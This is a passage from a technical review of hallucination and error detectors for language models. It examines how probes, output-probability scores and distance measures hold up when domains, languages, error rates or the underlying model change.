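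The subtraction shows that transferred probes had little practical advantage over the output scores, but the probes may still have used different information. Two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.70 can catch different errors, and combining them might then give 0.75. Orgad and colleagues did not test combinations, so their results don't rule out a modest general signal beyond output confidence.

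Even a small drop in AUROC on transfer can put a probe behind such training-free scores. *OpenHalDet* retrained the SAPLMA classifier on each of 17 datasets, so the classifier never had to transfer. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was still only 0.05 higher than that of the average token log-probability on question answering, 0.02 higher on summaries and 0.10 higher on tool use. On multiple-choice questions in several languages, it was 0.01 lower. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the benchmark's main comparison is below 0.50, although many are just above it. This suggests that the benchmark, too, may have reversed a method's scores whenever their AUROC would have been below 0.50.

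### Errors within a single task

Even one task contains different kinds of error. Orgad and colleagues had each model answer every question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. When asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it gave the right answer, Q, 15 times and X 15 times. Other questions produced more than ten different answers.

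On TriviaQA, probes identified questions to which the model gave many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at identifying questions on which the model kept repeating the same error, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. Methods based on semantic entropy have the same weakness. On arithmetic and Winobias, however, the probes identified repeated errors with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.91, so the weakness may be specific to factual recall.

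The researchers also used the error probe to choose among the 30 answers. Detecting which questions are hard doesn't help with this choice, because all the candidates answer the same question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer and 63% for the model's normal output. On arithmetic, the probe's choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the most frequent answer.

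The gains were largest on questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The model's normal output was right on 11% of these TriviaQA questions, a random choice among its samples on 15%, and the probe's choice on 53%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer while consistently writing a wrong one. The base version of Mistral is weaker evidence for this, because the probe's choice was right on 62% of all TriviaQA questions, slightly below the 63% for the model's normal output.

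### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Later work tested transfer with much smaller parts of the network. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. Using trivia questions, Gao and colleagues (2025) identified fewer than 0.1% of them as "hallucination neurons" whose activity predicts errors. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether these neurons also predict errors on other subjects.

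They measured the contribution of each neuron *j* by its activation $a_j$ and the length of the weight vector $w_j$ through which it affects the rest of the network:

$$c_j=a_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert$$

The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict errors from these contributions, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of neurons. They did this for 1,000 questions in each of six domains, with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each row of the table is a training domain, each column is a test domain, and the entries are AUROCs averaged over the five models.

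| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

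The average score is 0.78 when the training and test examples come from the same domain and 0.56 when they come from different domains. Code, where the task is to spot security flaws, is hard even when the training examples are also code. Excluding code raises the averages to 0.82 and 0.59, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Transfer is strongest between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to a shared need for structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, while the others ask for a free answer or a category.

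Format could also explain some of the strangest results. For one model, Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of only 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons linked to errors in one domain are linked to correct answers in the other. Another possible explanation is that the model says "yes" too often on code and "no" too often on moral questions. A classifier trained on code could then learn to treat "yes" as a sign of error, and would flag the moral answers most likely to be right. Under Orgad and colleagues' rule, the 0.21 would have counted as a transfer score of 0.79.

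The lists of neurons are less informative than the drop in AUROC. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average 47% of the neurons that appeared on either list appeared on both. For two lists of 100, that means about 64 shared neurons. Different lists for law and finance are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so the neurons may indicate errors without causing them.

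### When scores have different scales

A detector can also fail across domains even if it ranks the answers correctly within each one. Suppose higher scores indicate likely errors, and a detector gives two right answers in mathematics scores of 1 and 2 and two wrong ones 3 and 4. In history, the right answers score 11 and 12 and the wrong ones 13 and 14. The AUROC is 1 in each subject, but it falls to 0.75 if we pool the answers, because the right history answers score higher than the wrong mathematics answers. Only 12 of the 16 pairs of right and wrong answers are then in the correct order. A single threshold would also do badly, since 2.5 flags every history answer and 12.5 misses every mathematics error.

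More domains make this worse. If *k* domains have equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and their scores don't overlap at all, the pooled AUROC is

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\bar{A}}{k}+\frac{k-1}{2k}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average AUROC within the domains. Only one pair in *k* comes from a single domain, and the rest are right half the time.

The formula's predictions come close to the results of Yeats and colleagues, who pooled their numerical questions from three subjects. For the largest errors, the hidden score's AUROCs within the three subjects average 0.71, so the formula predicts 0.57 for the pooled answers, which matches the measured value. The prediction for matrix entropy, 0.56, also matches, and the prediction for the attention score is 0.58, compared with a measured 0.60. This is only a rough check, because each figure comes from whichever layer did best, but it suggests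 that differences in scale between subjects can account for nearly all the loss in AUROC.

On RAGTruth, pooling instead raised AUROC, as detectors could gain from recognising the type of task. A pooled AUROC can therefore be much higher or much lower than a detector's AUROC within each domain.

### Arabic and English

A change of language can alter the scale and meaning of the signals. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested this with six models that can answer in Arabic. It used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, which keeps the subject matter the same. It also used HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

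Their detector measures how much the hidden states and attention weights change between layers. It feeds these measurements into a small neural network, along with statistics such as the lowest top-token probability in the answer. Because the between-layer measurements describe change rather than content, they might depend less on language than the hidden states themselves do.

Results varied widely between models even without a change of language. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B had the best AUROC on the English questions (0.83) and on HalluScore (0.80), while Ministral-8B had the best on the translated questions (0.79). Phi-4-mini reached only 0.57 on HalluScore. Training on one language and testing on the other lowered performance for all six models, though some signal remained for most of them. Phi-4-mini and Aya lost less than ALLaM and SILMA, two models built mainly for Arabic. This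 fits the idea that multilingual models represent both languages more similarly.

The test sets are small, with 193 questions from TruthfulQA and 206 from HalluScore. At that size, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, so differences of a few hundredths between models may be noise.

The detector also needed a batch of unlabeled answers in the new language. Arabic token probabilities tended to be lower than English ones, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled each feature by rank within each language, which set the median value to zero in both. This can hide a real difference between the languages. If a model makes far more errors in Arabic, an Arabic answer with the median value is more likely to be wrong than an English one, but the rescaling treats them the same.

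Label-free translation scores don't require fitting a detector in one language and using it in another. In the 18-direction HalOmi test, sequence log-probability worked about as well in low-resource directions as in high-resource ones. It has no fitted weights, but a threshold chosen for one language may still be wrong for another.

### Asking about truth before reading the hidden state

One way to improve transfer is to change the prompt so that hidden states depend more on truth and less on the topic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called PRISM:

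1. Put the statement into a question, such as "Does the statement 'Oranjestad is a city in Aruba' accurately reflect the truth?"
2. Run the model on this text and take the hidden state of the last token.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as SAPLMA, on these hidden states.
4. Wrap new statements in the same question before classifying them.

To choose the wording, they had GPT-4o write ten versions of the question. For each one they computed the truth direction $\theta$ and the share of all variation that lies along it:

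$$R=\frac{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}\,\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and its trace, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, is their total variance. The best wording raised the share from 7% to 15%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the truth directions of six topics, from animals to inventions, which bears on the dispute over whether there is a general signal. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the cosine similarity between two topics' directions averaged 0.46 when the model was not asked whether the statement was correct. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions would have a similarity near 0, and a single shared direction would give 1, so the topics share part of their signal. Adding a simple question about whether the statement was correct raised the average to 0.79.

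When the researchers trained SAPLMA on one topic and tested it on the others, its average accuracy also rose, from 66% to 77%. When they trained it only on affirmative statements, its accuracy on negated ones rose from 49% to 73%. Accuracy on statements joined by "or" barely improved, from 50% to 53%. Checking only whether the model favoured "Yes" or "No" gave 62% accuracy across the six topics, so the hidden states held more information than the reply.

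The team chose the wording using labels from all six topics, including the test topics. This probably matters little, because all ten versions raised a simpler classifier's results from 56% to between 69% and 77%.

Nearly all of these tests used statements supplied to the model. The gain was smaller on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, where SAPLMA's AUROC rose from 0.64–0.67 to 0.69–0.72, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a correct answer.

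*OpenHalDet*, an outside benchmark, compared PRISM with SAPLMA on question answering. PRISM scored 0.01 higher for one of four models and 0.02 to 0.07 lower for the other three. The benchmark retrained both methods on every dataset, so it did not measure transfer, which PRISM was designed to improve. The results do suggest that PRISM's guiding question brings little or no benefit when labelled answers from the same task are available.

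### Removing the direction of the question

Another method subtracts information about the question from the hidden state of the answer. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, call it QAOD, for question-answer orthogonal decomposition. They take the hidden states of the question's last token, $h_Q$, and the answer's last token, $h_A$, and remove the part of $h_A$ that points in the direction of $h_Q$:

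$$v=h_A-\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q$$

If $h_Q$ is (3, 4) and $h_A$ is (5, 5), the part to remove from $h_A$ is (4.2, 5.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The method repeats this in every layer. It then selects layers where right and wrong answers differ most, avoiding layers that resemble one another, and keeps the most informative numbers in each. A small neural network uses these numbers to classify the answer.

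Yao and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture of general datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ. The table gives the AUROC. For comparison, the last row shows QAOD trained on BioASQ itself.

| Detector | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| QAOD, remainder and question | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
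| QAOD, remainder only | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| QAOD, remainder only, trained on BioASQ | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

When QAOD used only the remainder, it lost just 0.02 to 0.03 on a new domain. Adding the question's hidden state gave the best results on familiar datasets but made transfer worse. The largest reported gain, 21 points, is over SAPLMA on Qwen3-14B. The gain over the best competing probe for each model is 11 to 19 points.

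Removing the question's direction accounts for only part of QAOD's lead over SAPLMA. A detector that used the same selection of layers and numbers but left the answer's hidden state intact scored 0.66 for Qwen3-14B and 0.72 for Qwen3-30B, so the selection step and other design differences explain about half of the lead for the smaller model and more than half for the larger one. Removing a random direction instead gave 0.64 and 0.73, so the choice of direction matters.

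A detector that used only the question scored 0.71 and 0.73, higher than the one that used only the answer. Much of the transferable signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is wrong. QAOD removes only one direction, and what remains can still contain information about difficulty. Tests on several answers to the same question, such as Orgad and colleagues' selection among 30 samples, would show how much QAOD detects besides difficulty. All four datasets also involve factual questions, so the results don't rule out signals that are specific to a skill.

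### Comparing an answer with altered versions

Yeats and colleagues address the problem of scale by giving each answer its own yardstick. Their *perturbation normalisation* works like this:

1. Find the tokens that contain the answer.
2. Make several copies of the response with a different answer in each. For numbers, they added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5.
3. Run the model on every copy and compute the score, such as the hidden score.
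4. Subtract the average score of the copies from the original's score, and divide by their standard deviation.

Suppose a response scores 40 and its six altered copies score 41, 42, 43, 43, 44 and 45. The copies have a mean of 43 and a standard deviation of 1.29, so the response's normalised score is −2.3. If all seven scores were 100 points higher in another subject, the normalised score would be the same. A correct answer should score well below its altered copies, while a wrong answer should score about the same as its copies.

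On the pooled subjects, this normalisation raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from about 0.55 to 0.96 with the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 with the attention score. A correction of scale alone could not achieve this, because the hidden score had reached only 0.88, 0.66 and 0.51 within the separate subjects before normalisation. The comparison evidently adds information by testing whether the model treats one answer differently from its neighbours.

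The method needs seven runs instead of one, and a sensible set of alternatives, which is easy to produce for a number but harder for a name or an explanation. Yeats and colleagues tested it on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with supplied template answers.

### Following up on the answer

A detector can also simulate several follow-up turns after the model answers and measure the model's uncertainty at each one. Across several domains, this uncertainty fluctuates more in dialogues that start from a hallucination than in those that start from a correct answer.

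Scoring how much uncertainty changes between turns, rather than its level, also helps with differences in scale between domains. If uncertainty runs 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 in one domain and 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 in another, the largest change is 0.1 in both. A dialogue that runs 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 has a largest change of 0.7, which would be suspicious in either domain. In its developers' tests, a detector of this kind transferred better than other methods, including some designed for transfer. The extra turns require more computation, and the detector would probably miss a misconception that the model repeats with steady uncertainty.

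### Training on a mixture

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied data, which Orgad and colleagues recommend exploring. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on five topics and averaged 83% accuracy on the sixth with Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on one topic at a time and reached 66%. They also used the chat version of the model and its last layer, so more varied training data is only one possible reason for the difference.

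Training on varied data from one kind of task may not be enough for a classifier to transfer to a new domain. In Yao and colleagues' study, SAPLMA classifiers trained on three datasets of general questions scored only 0.55 to 0.64 on biomedical questions. The three datasets covered many subjects, but each has its own style of question, and a classifier can learn each style separately rather than what they have in common.

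The best evidence that wider transfer is possible comes from Obeso and colleagues' probes, which detected errors in mathematics after training only on invented entities. In mathematics, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it beat the best uncertainty score by 0.07 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Larger models may have a more general error signal, which the transfer tests could not have detected because they used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

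## Changes in the inputs, the error rate and the model

Researchers usually test a detector on outputs from one model, with a fixed mix of right and wrong answers. After release, users may enter unfamiliar text, errors may become rarer or more common, and the developer may replace the model. These changes cause different problems, and some make a detector's threshold useless without changing its AUROC.

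### Inputs far from the training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned the encoder-decoder model PEGASUS to write short summaries of BBC articles. When they gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted." The model gave this summary for an article about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police and for another about a potato crisp shaped like a skull.

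Output probabilities did not help identify these articles as unfamiliar. *Perplexity* is $e^{-\text{TP}}$, where TP is the average log-probability of the tokens. It had an AUROC of 0.42 for distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, so the model tended to be slightly more confident on the unfamiliar articles. Averaging over ten dropout runs raised the AUROC only to 0.50, although dropout had responded to unfamiliar text in Fomicheva and colleagues' Estonian–English test.

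Ren and colleagues instead measured how far a text lies from the training data. They average the encoder's final hidden states over the input, or the decoder's over the output, to get one vector *x*. From the vectors of many training examples they compute a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new text is

$$\text{MD}(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

A deviation counts for more in directions where the training texts vary little. The *relative* distance subtracts the same measure computed from a broad collection of web text, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

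$$\text{RMD}(x)=\text{MD}(x)-(x-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0)$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers, which both average zero in the training data and in the web text. Their variances are 4 and 1 in the training data and 4 and 9 in the web text. A text at (6, 0) and a text at (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the training data. The text at (6, 0) is just as unusual among web pages, so its relative distance is 9 − 9 = 0. The text at (0, 3) is ordinary for the web, so its relative distance is 9 − 1 = 8.

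The method needs examples of the training data but no quality labels. The table shows how well each score separated unfamiliar text from text like the training data. The translation model was a transformer trained on English–French text. Distances are computed from the output for summaries and from the input for translations.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
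|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Summaries: casual dialogues | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Translations: medical | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Translations: IT | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Translations: Koran | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Translations: law | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

These AUROCs measure how well a score distinguishes a different domain from the training domain, not how well it detects errors. For example, no score marked the legal texts as unfamiliar, although they came from a different domain, but the system translated them better than any other test set, including held-out text from the training domain. The legal texts also shared many words and phrases with the training data.

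### Withholding doubtful outputs

Ren and colleagues combined the relative distance with perplexity to decide which outputs to withhold. They ranked all outputs by each score, converted the ranks to percentiles and added the two. If one of 200 outputs ranks 20th by perplexity and 190th by distance, its percentiles are 10 and 95, and its total is 105. Another that ranks 80th by perplexity and 60th by distance has a total of 40 + 30 = 70. The system withholds the first output before the second, even though the first has lower perplexity, meaning the model was more confident in it.

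For the summaries, crowd workers rated 100 examples from each of four sources. The table gives the *Kendall rank correlation* between each score and these ratings. This is roughly the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Dialogues | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
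| Relative distance of the output | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Both combined | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Perplexity predicted quality best on familiar articles and hardly at all on Reddit stories and dialogues, while the distance showed the opposite pattern. With 100 summaries per source, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the trend is more reliable than any single correlation.

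For translation, combining the scores raised the correlation with an automatic quality measure from 0.29 to 0.36 over all test sets, slightly above the 0.34 of a version of COMET trained on human ratings. But the combination lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.16 on the Koran alone, and from 0.23 to 0.15 on IT texts, so someone who translates only IT texts would do better with just perplexity. Much of the overall gain therefore comes from ranking whole domains by difficulty.

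As the system withheld more summaries, it withheld those of Reddit stories and dialogues first. It kept nearly all the news summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. In translation, the distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of its output, but combining the two did best at almost every withholding rate.

A practical drawback of percentiles is that they depend on the other outputs in the collection. If every new input comes from an unfamiliar domain, the percentiles still run from 0 to 100, and the system withholds the same share of outputs as before. A developer can avoid this by ranking each new output against a fixed collection of outputs from before the change.

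### Distances in general language models

The training data of a general language model is very large and usually secret, so outsiders can't compute its mean and covariance. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own good answers instead. This method therefore needs correctness labels, which Ren and colleagues' method did not.

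They first used one averaged vector per answer, as in the earlier work. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, this was mostly no better than withholding answers at random. Computing a distance for each token and then averaging the distances worked better, especially in the middle layers. Their full method computes these averages in every layer and fits a linear regression to them, using labelled answers. One version adds the probability of the whole answer as an input to the regression, and a hybrid version combines that probability with the regression's output afterwards.

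They scored the methods by the *prediction–rejection ratio*. For each detector, one plots the average quality of the remaining answers as the system withholds more of them, and takes the area *A* under this curve:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{detector}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

If random withholding gives an area of 0.70, a perfect order gives 0.90 and the detector gives 0.80, the ratio is 0.5. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Same" means the training data included answers from the test dataset's training portion, and "other" means all the training data came from other datasets.

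| Detector | TruthfulQA, same | TruthfulQA, other | SciQ, same | SciQ, other | MMLU, same | MMLU, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability (no training) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SAPLMA | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Distances and probability in one regression | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Hybrid | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

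SAPLMA became nearly useless on unfamiliar datasets, while the hybrid matched or beat answer probability. The hybrid even did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, when it was trained without MMLU data. That result is hard to explain, and it's a reason not to rely on any single figure in the table.

A broader comparison was less favourable to distance-based scores. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on four datasets and three models. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 dataset-model combinations. The researchers suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because the same model produces correct answers too.

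These results are consistent with those of Ren and colleagues, because Agnimo and colleagues fitted each distance on the same dataset they tested it on, so the inputs had not shifted. Ren and colleagues had also found the distance nearly useless without a shift, with a correlation of 0.05 for the BBC summaries. The distance can therefore give a reason to distrust an output on unfamiliar input, but a small distance is little reason to trust one.

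Neither study of language models included translation, so it remains unclear whether token-level distances would help there.

### When the error rate changes

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct outputs. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 400 wrong ones and 100 correct ones, so 80% of its flags are right. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 of them and 190 of the 950 correct ones, so only 17% of its flags are right.

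The detector ranks outputs exactly as well as before, and its AUROC is the same. In general, if it catches a share *s* of errors and flags a share *f* of correct outputs, and the error rate is $\pi$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Error rates can vary far more than in this example. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, had four small models answer 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models got 2.5% of the answers wrong on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science), 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. Here is what the 80%/20% detector would do at those rates, per 1,000 outputs:

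| Error rate | Outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors among outputs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 215 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 230 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 80% | 20% |
| 74% | 644 | 92% | 42% |
| 93% | 758 | 98% | 77% |

At a 2.5% error rate, a human checking the flagged outputs would find that nine out of ten are correct. At a 93% error rate, almost all the flagged outputs are wrong, but so are most of the outputs that pass.

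Cherif also chose thresholds for six detectors on one dataset and applied them to the others. Thresholds from Natural Questions had an average F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, and thresholds from TruthfulQA had 0.82 on Natural Questions. These scores are not evidence that the thresholds transfer well, because flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions. On ARC-Challenge, both sets of thresholds scored 0.06. Flagging every answer would give 0.05, so the thresholds probably came close to flagging everything.

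The ARC-Challenge result is based on only five wrong answers, and the datasets also differ in subject and format. But the error rate alone can change F1 greatly. A detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones would have an F1 of 0.88 at a 93% error rate and 0.17 at a 2.5% error rate.

If only the error rate has changed, a developer can correct for it without new labels. For a detector that outputs a calibrated probability of error *p*, fitted at the error rate $\pi$, the corrected odds at a new rate $\pi'$ are

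$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'(1-\pi)}{\pi(1-\pi')}$$

When the error rate is 50%, a predicted probability of error of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. When the error rate is 5%, the same evidence gives odds of only 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 0.17.

The developer can also estimate the new rate from the share of outputs flagged, *q*:

$$\pi'=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the same detector flags 23% of outputs, the estimated error rate is (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 5%. With 1,000 outputs, this estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

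Both corrections fail if the new errors look different from the old ones, because *s* and *f* then change as well. Measuring *s* and *f* again requires labelled outputs, and more of them when errors are rare. To find 50 wrong outputs in a random sample, a developer has to label about 100 outputs at a 50% error rate but 2,000 at 2.5%. Labelling only flagged outputs would take less work, but those labels can't be used to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

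### Fine-tuning and output scores

Fine-tuning can make errors easier to detect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on question-answering datasets. Accuracy rose by at most about six percentage points, but several detectors improved more. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, training with LoRA adapters raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88 for semantic entropy and from 0.76 to 0.87 for answer probability. Average token entropy improved less consistently, and for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA it became slightly worse at detecting errors.

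The researchers link the gains from repeated sampling to answers that vary less in length after fine-tuning. Prompting Llama for short answers did not produce the same improvement on TriviaQA or Natural Questions. But it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.71 to 0.77 on SQuAD, so answer format may explain part of the effect there.

The old threshold may stop working even if the ranking improves. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning cut the average answer from about 12 tokens to 5. Shorter answers tend to have higher total probabilities, so a threshold on answer probability set before fine-tuning would probably flag too few answers.

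Hu and colleagues also trained new probes on the fine-tuned models. The AUROC rose from 0.81 to about 0.85 for Llama on TriviaQA, but fell for all three models on Natural Questions. Since they trained these probes with labels after fine-tuning, the results don't show whether a probe trained before fine-tuning would still work.

### Old probes on new models

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a probe still works after the model changes. It applied correctness probes to later versions of a model from the same training run. A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. On Apertus-8B, early probes scored 0.72 to 0.77 on later versions. A probe that used LoRA adapters dropped from 0.67 to 0.56.

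The paper attributes this stability to the model's architecture rather than its particular weights. The experiment can't establish that, because each version started from the previous version's weights. A model with the same architecture, trained from a new random initialization, could have quite differently arranged hidden states. If a new model's hidden states have a different length, the old probe can't run on them.

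Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested larger changes with probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, then ran it unchanged on two models derived from that base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples. On prompts similar to the training data, the AUROC changed by −0.01 to +0.03.

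The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had nevertheless rotated by 17° to 35°. In a simple model with two round clouds of points, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation after a rotation by an angle $\theta$, or 87% for 30°. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

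The threshold transferred less well. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Similarly, when the error rate changes, the ranking can stay accurate while the flags become less useful.

Reinforcement learning can reduce a probe's accuracy more. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe for information given in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on a coding reward. Refitting the probe with new labels on each version of the model brought the final score up to 0.792, recovering about half the loss. But Tsatsos found that other models' hidden states barely changed after reinforcement learning, so the type of training alone doesn't predict whether a probe will keep working.

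The position that a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes that identify who wrote a text. When they read hidden states within the text, the probes worked almost as well after being moved from base to post-trained models. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model often did worse than probes on the base model. This is a concern for error detectors because they often read the end of a prompt or an answer. But these probes, like those for harmful requests, were not built to detect errors.

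*Quantisation* saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, and this rounding slightly changes the hidden states. Tsatsos ran the largest models, both the base model and its successors, in 4-bit form, and the probes worked. Because no probe was moved from a full-precision model to a quantised one, the experiment doesn't show whether such a probe would keep its accuracy or its threshold.

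### What recalibration costs

The number of labels needed depends on what has changed. If the detector still ranks outputs well, the developer only needs a new threshold. Marashian and colleagues set their threshold with 100 labelled sentences per language, each containing many words to check. Refitting the detector takes more labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that 200 to 500 labelled answers worked nearly as well as 2,000 to 5,000 on nine of their eleven datasets. Tsatsos's probes used 450 labelled prompts. These numbers apply when there is a reasonable supply of both correct and incorrect outputs, and the developer would need more labels if errors were rare.

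Testing a detector on the right kind of task may matter more than testing it on the exact model. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 scores in each setting and compared the rankings by Kendall's correlation. When only the model changed, the correlation averaged 0.30 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. When only the dataset changed, it was 0.09 to 0.13, so a score's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. The three models were fairly similar, though, and a change to a very different model might matter more.

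### Who can read the signals

Anyone with suitable hardware can read every internal value of an open model. The developer of a closed model can do the same, but customers generally can't, and outside auditors need the developer's permission. A company can still give customers token probabilities along with the text. If it returns probabilities for only each chosen token and a few alternatives, a customer can compute the sequence log-probability but not the exact entropy.

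| What a user can read | Detectors that work with it |
|---|---|
| Text only | agreement between repeated answers, stated confidence, probes on another model that reads the text |
| Text and token probabilities | also sequence log-probability and, with enough alternatives, estimates of entropy |
| Hidden states and attention weights | also probes on the model itself, Mahalanobis distances and attention scores |

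When a company replaces a model, a customer's access can change, which can change the choice of detectors. Probes on a separate observer model avoid this problem because the observer stays the same when the closed model changes. Rathmayr and colleagues found that such probes worked almost as well on answers from a model that was not represented in the probes' training data.

A new task is harder for probes. Probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The drop on dialogue may be because RAGTruth contains no dialogue, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't work for them. The scores on questions may be high partly because HaluEval's wrong answers are often easy to recognise by their wording.
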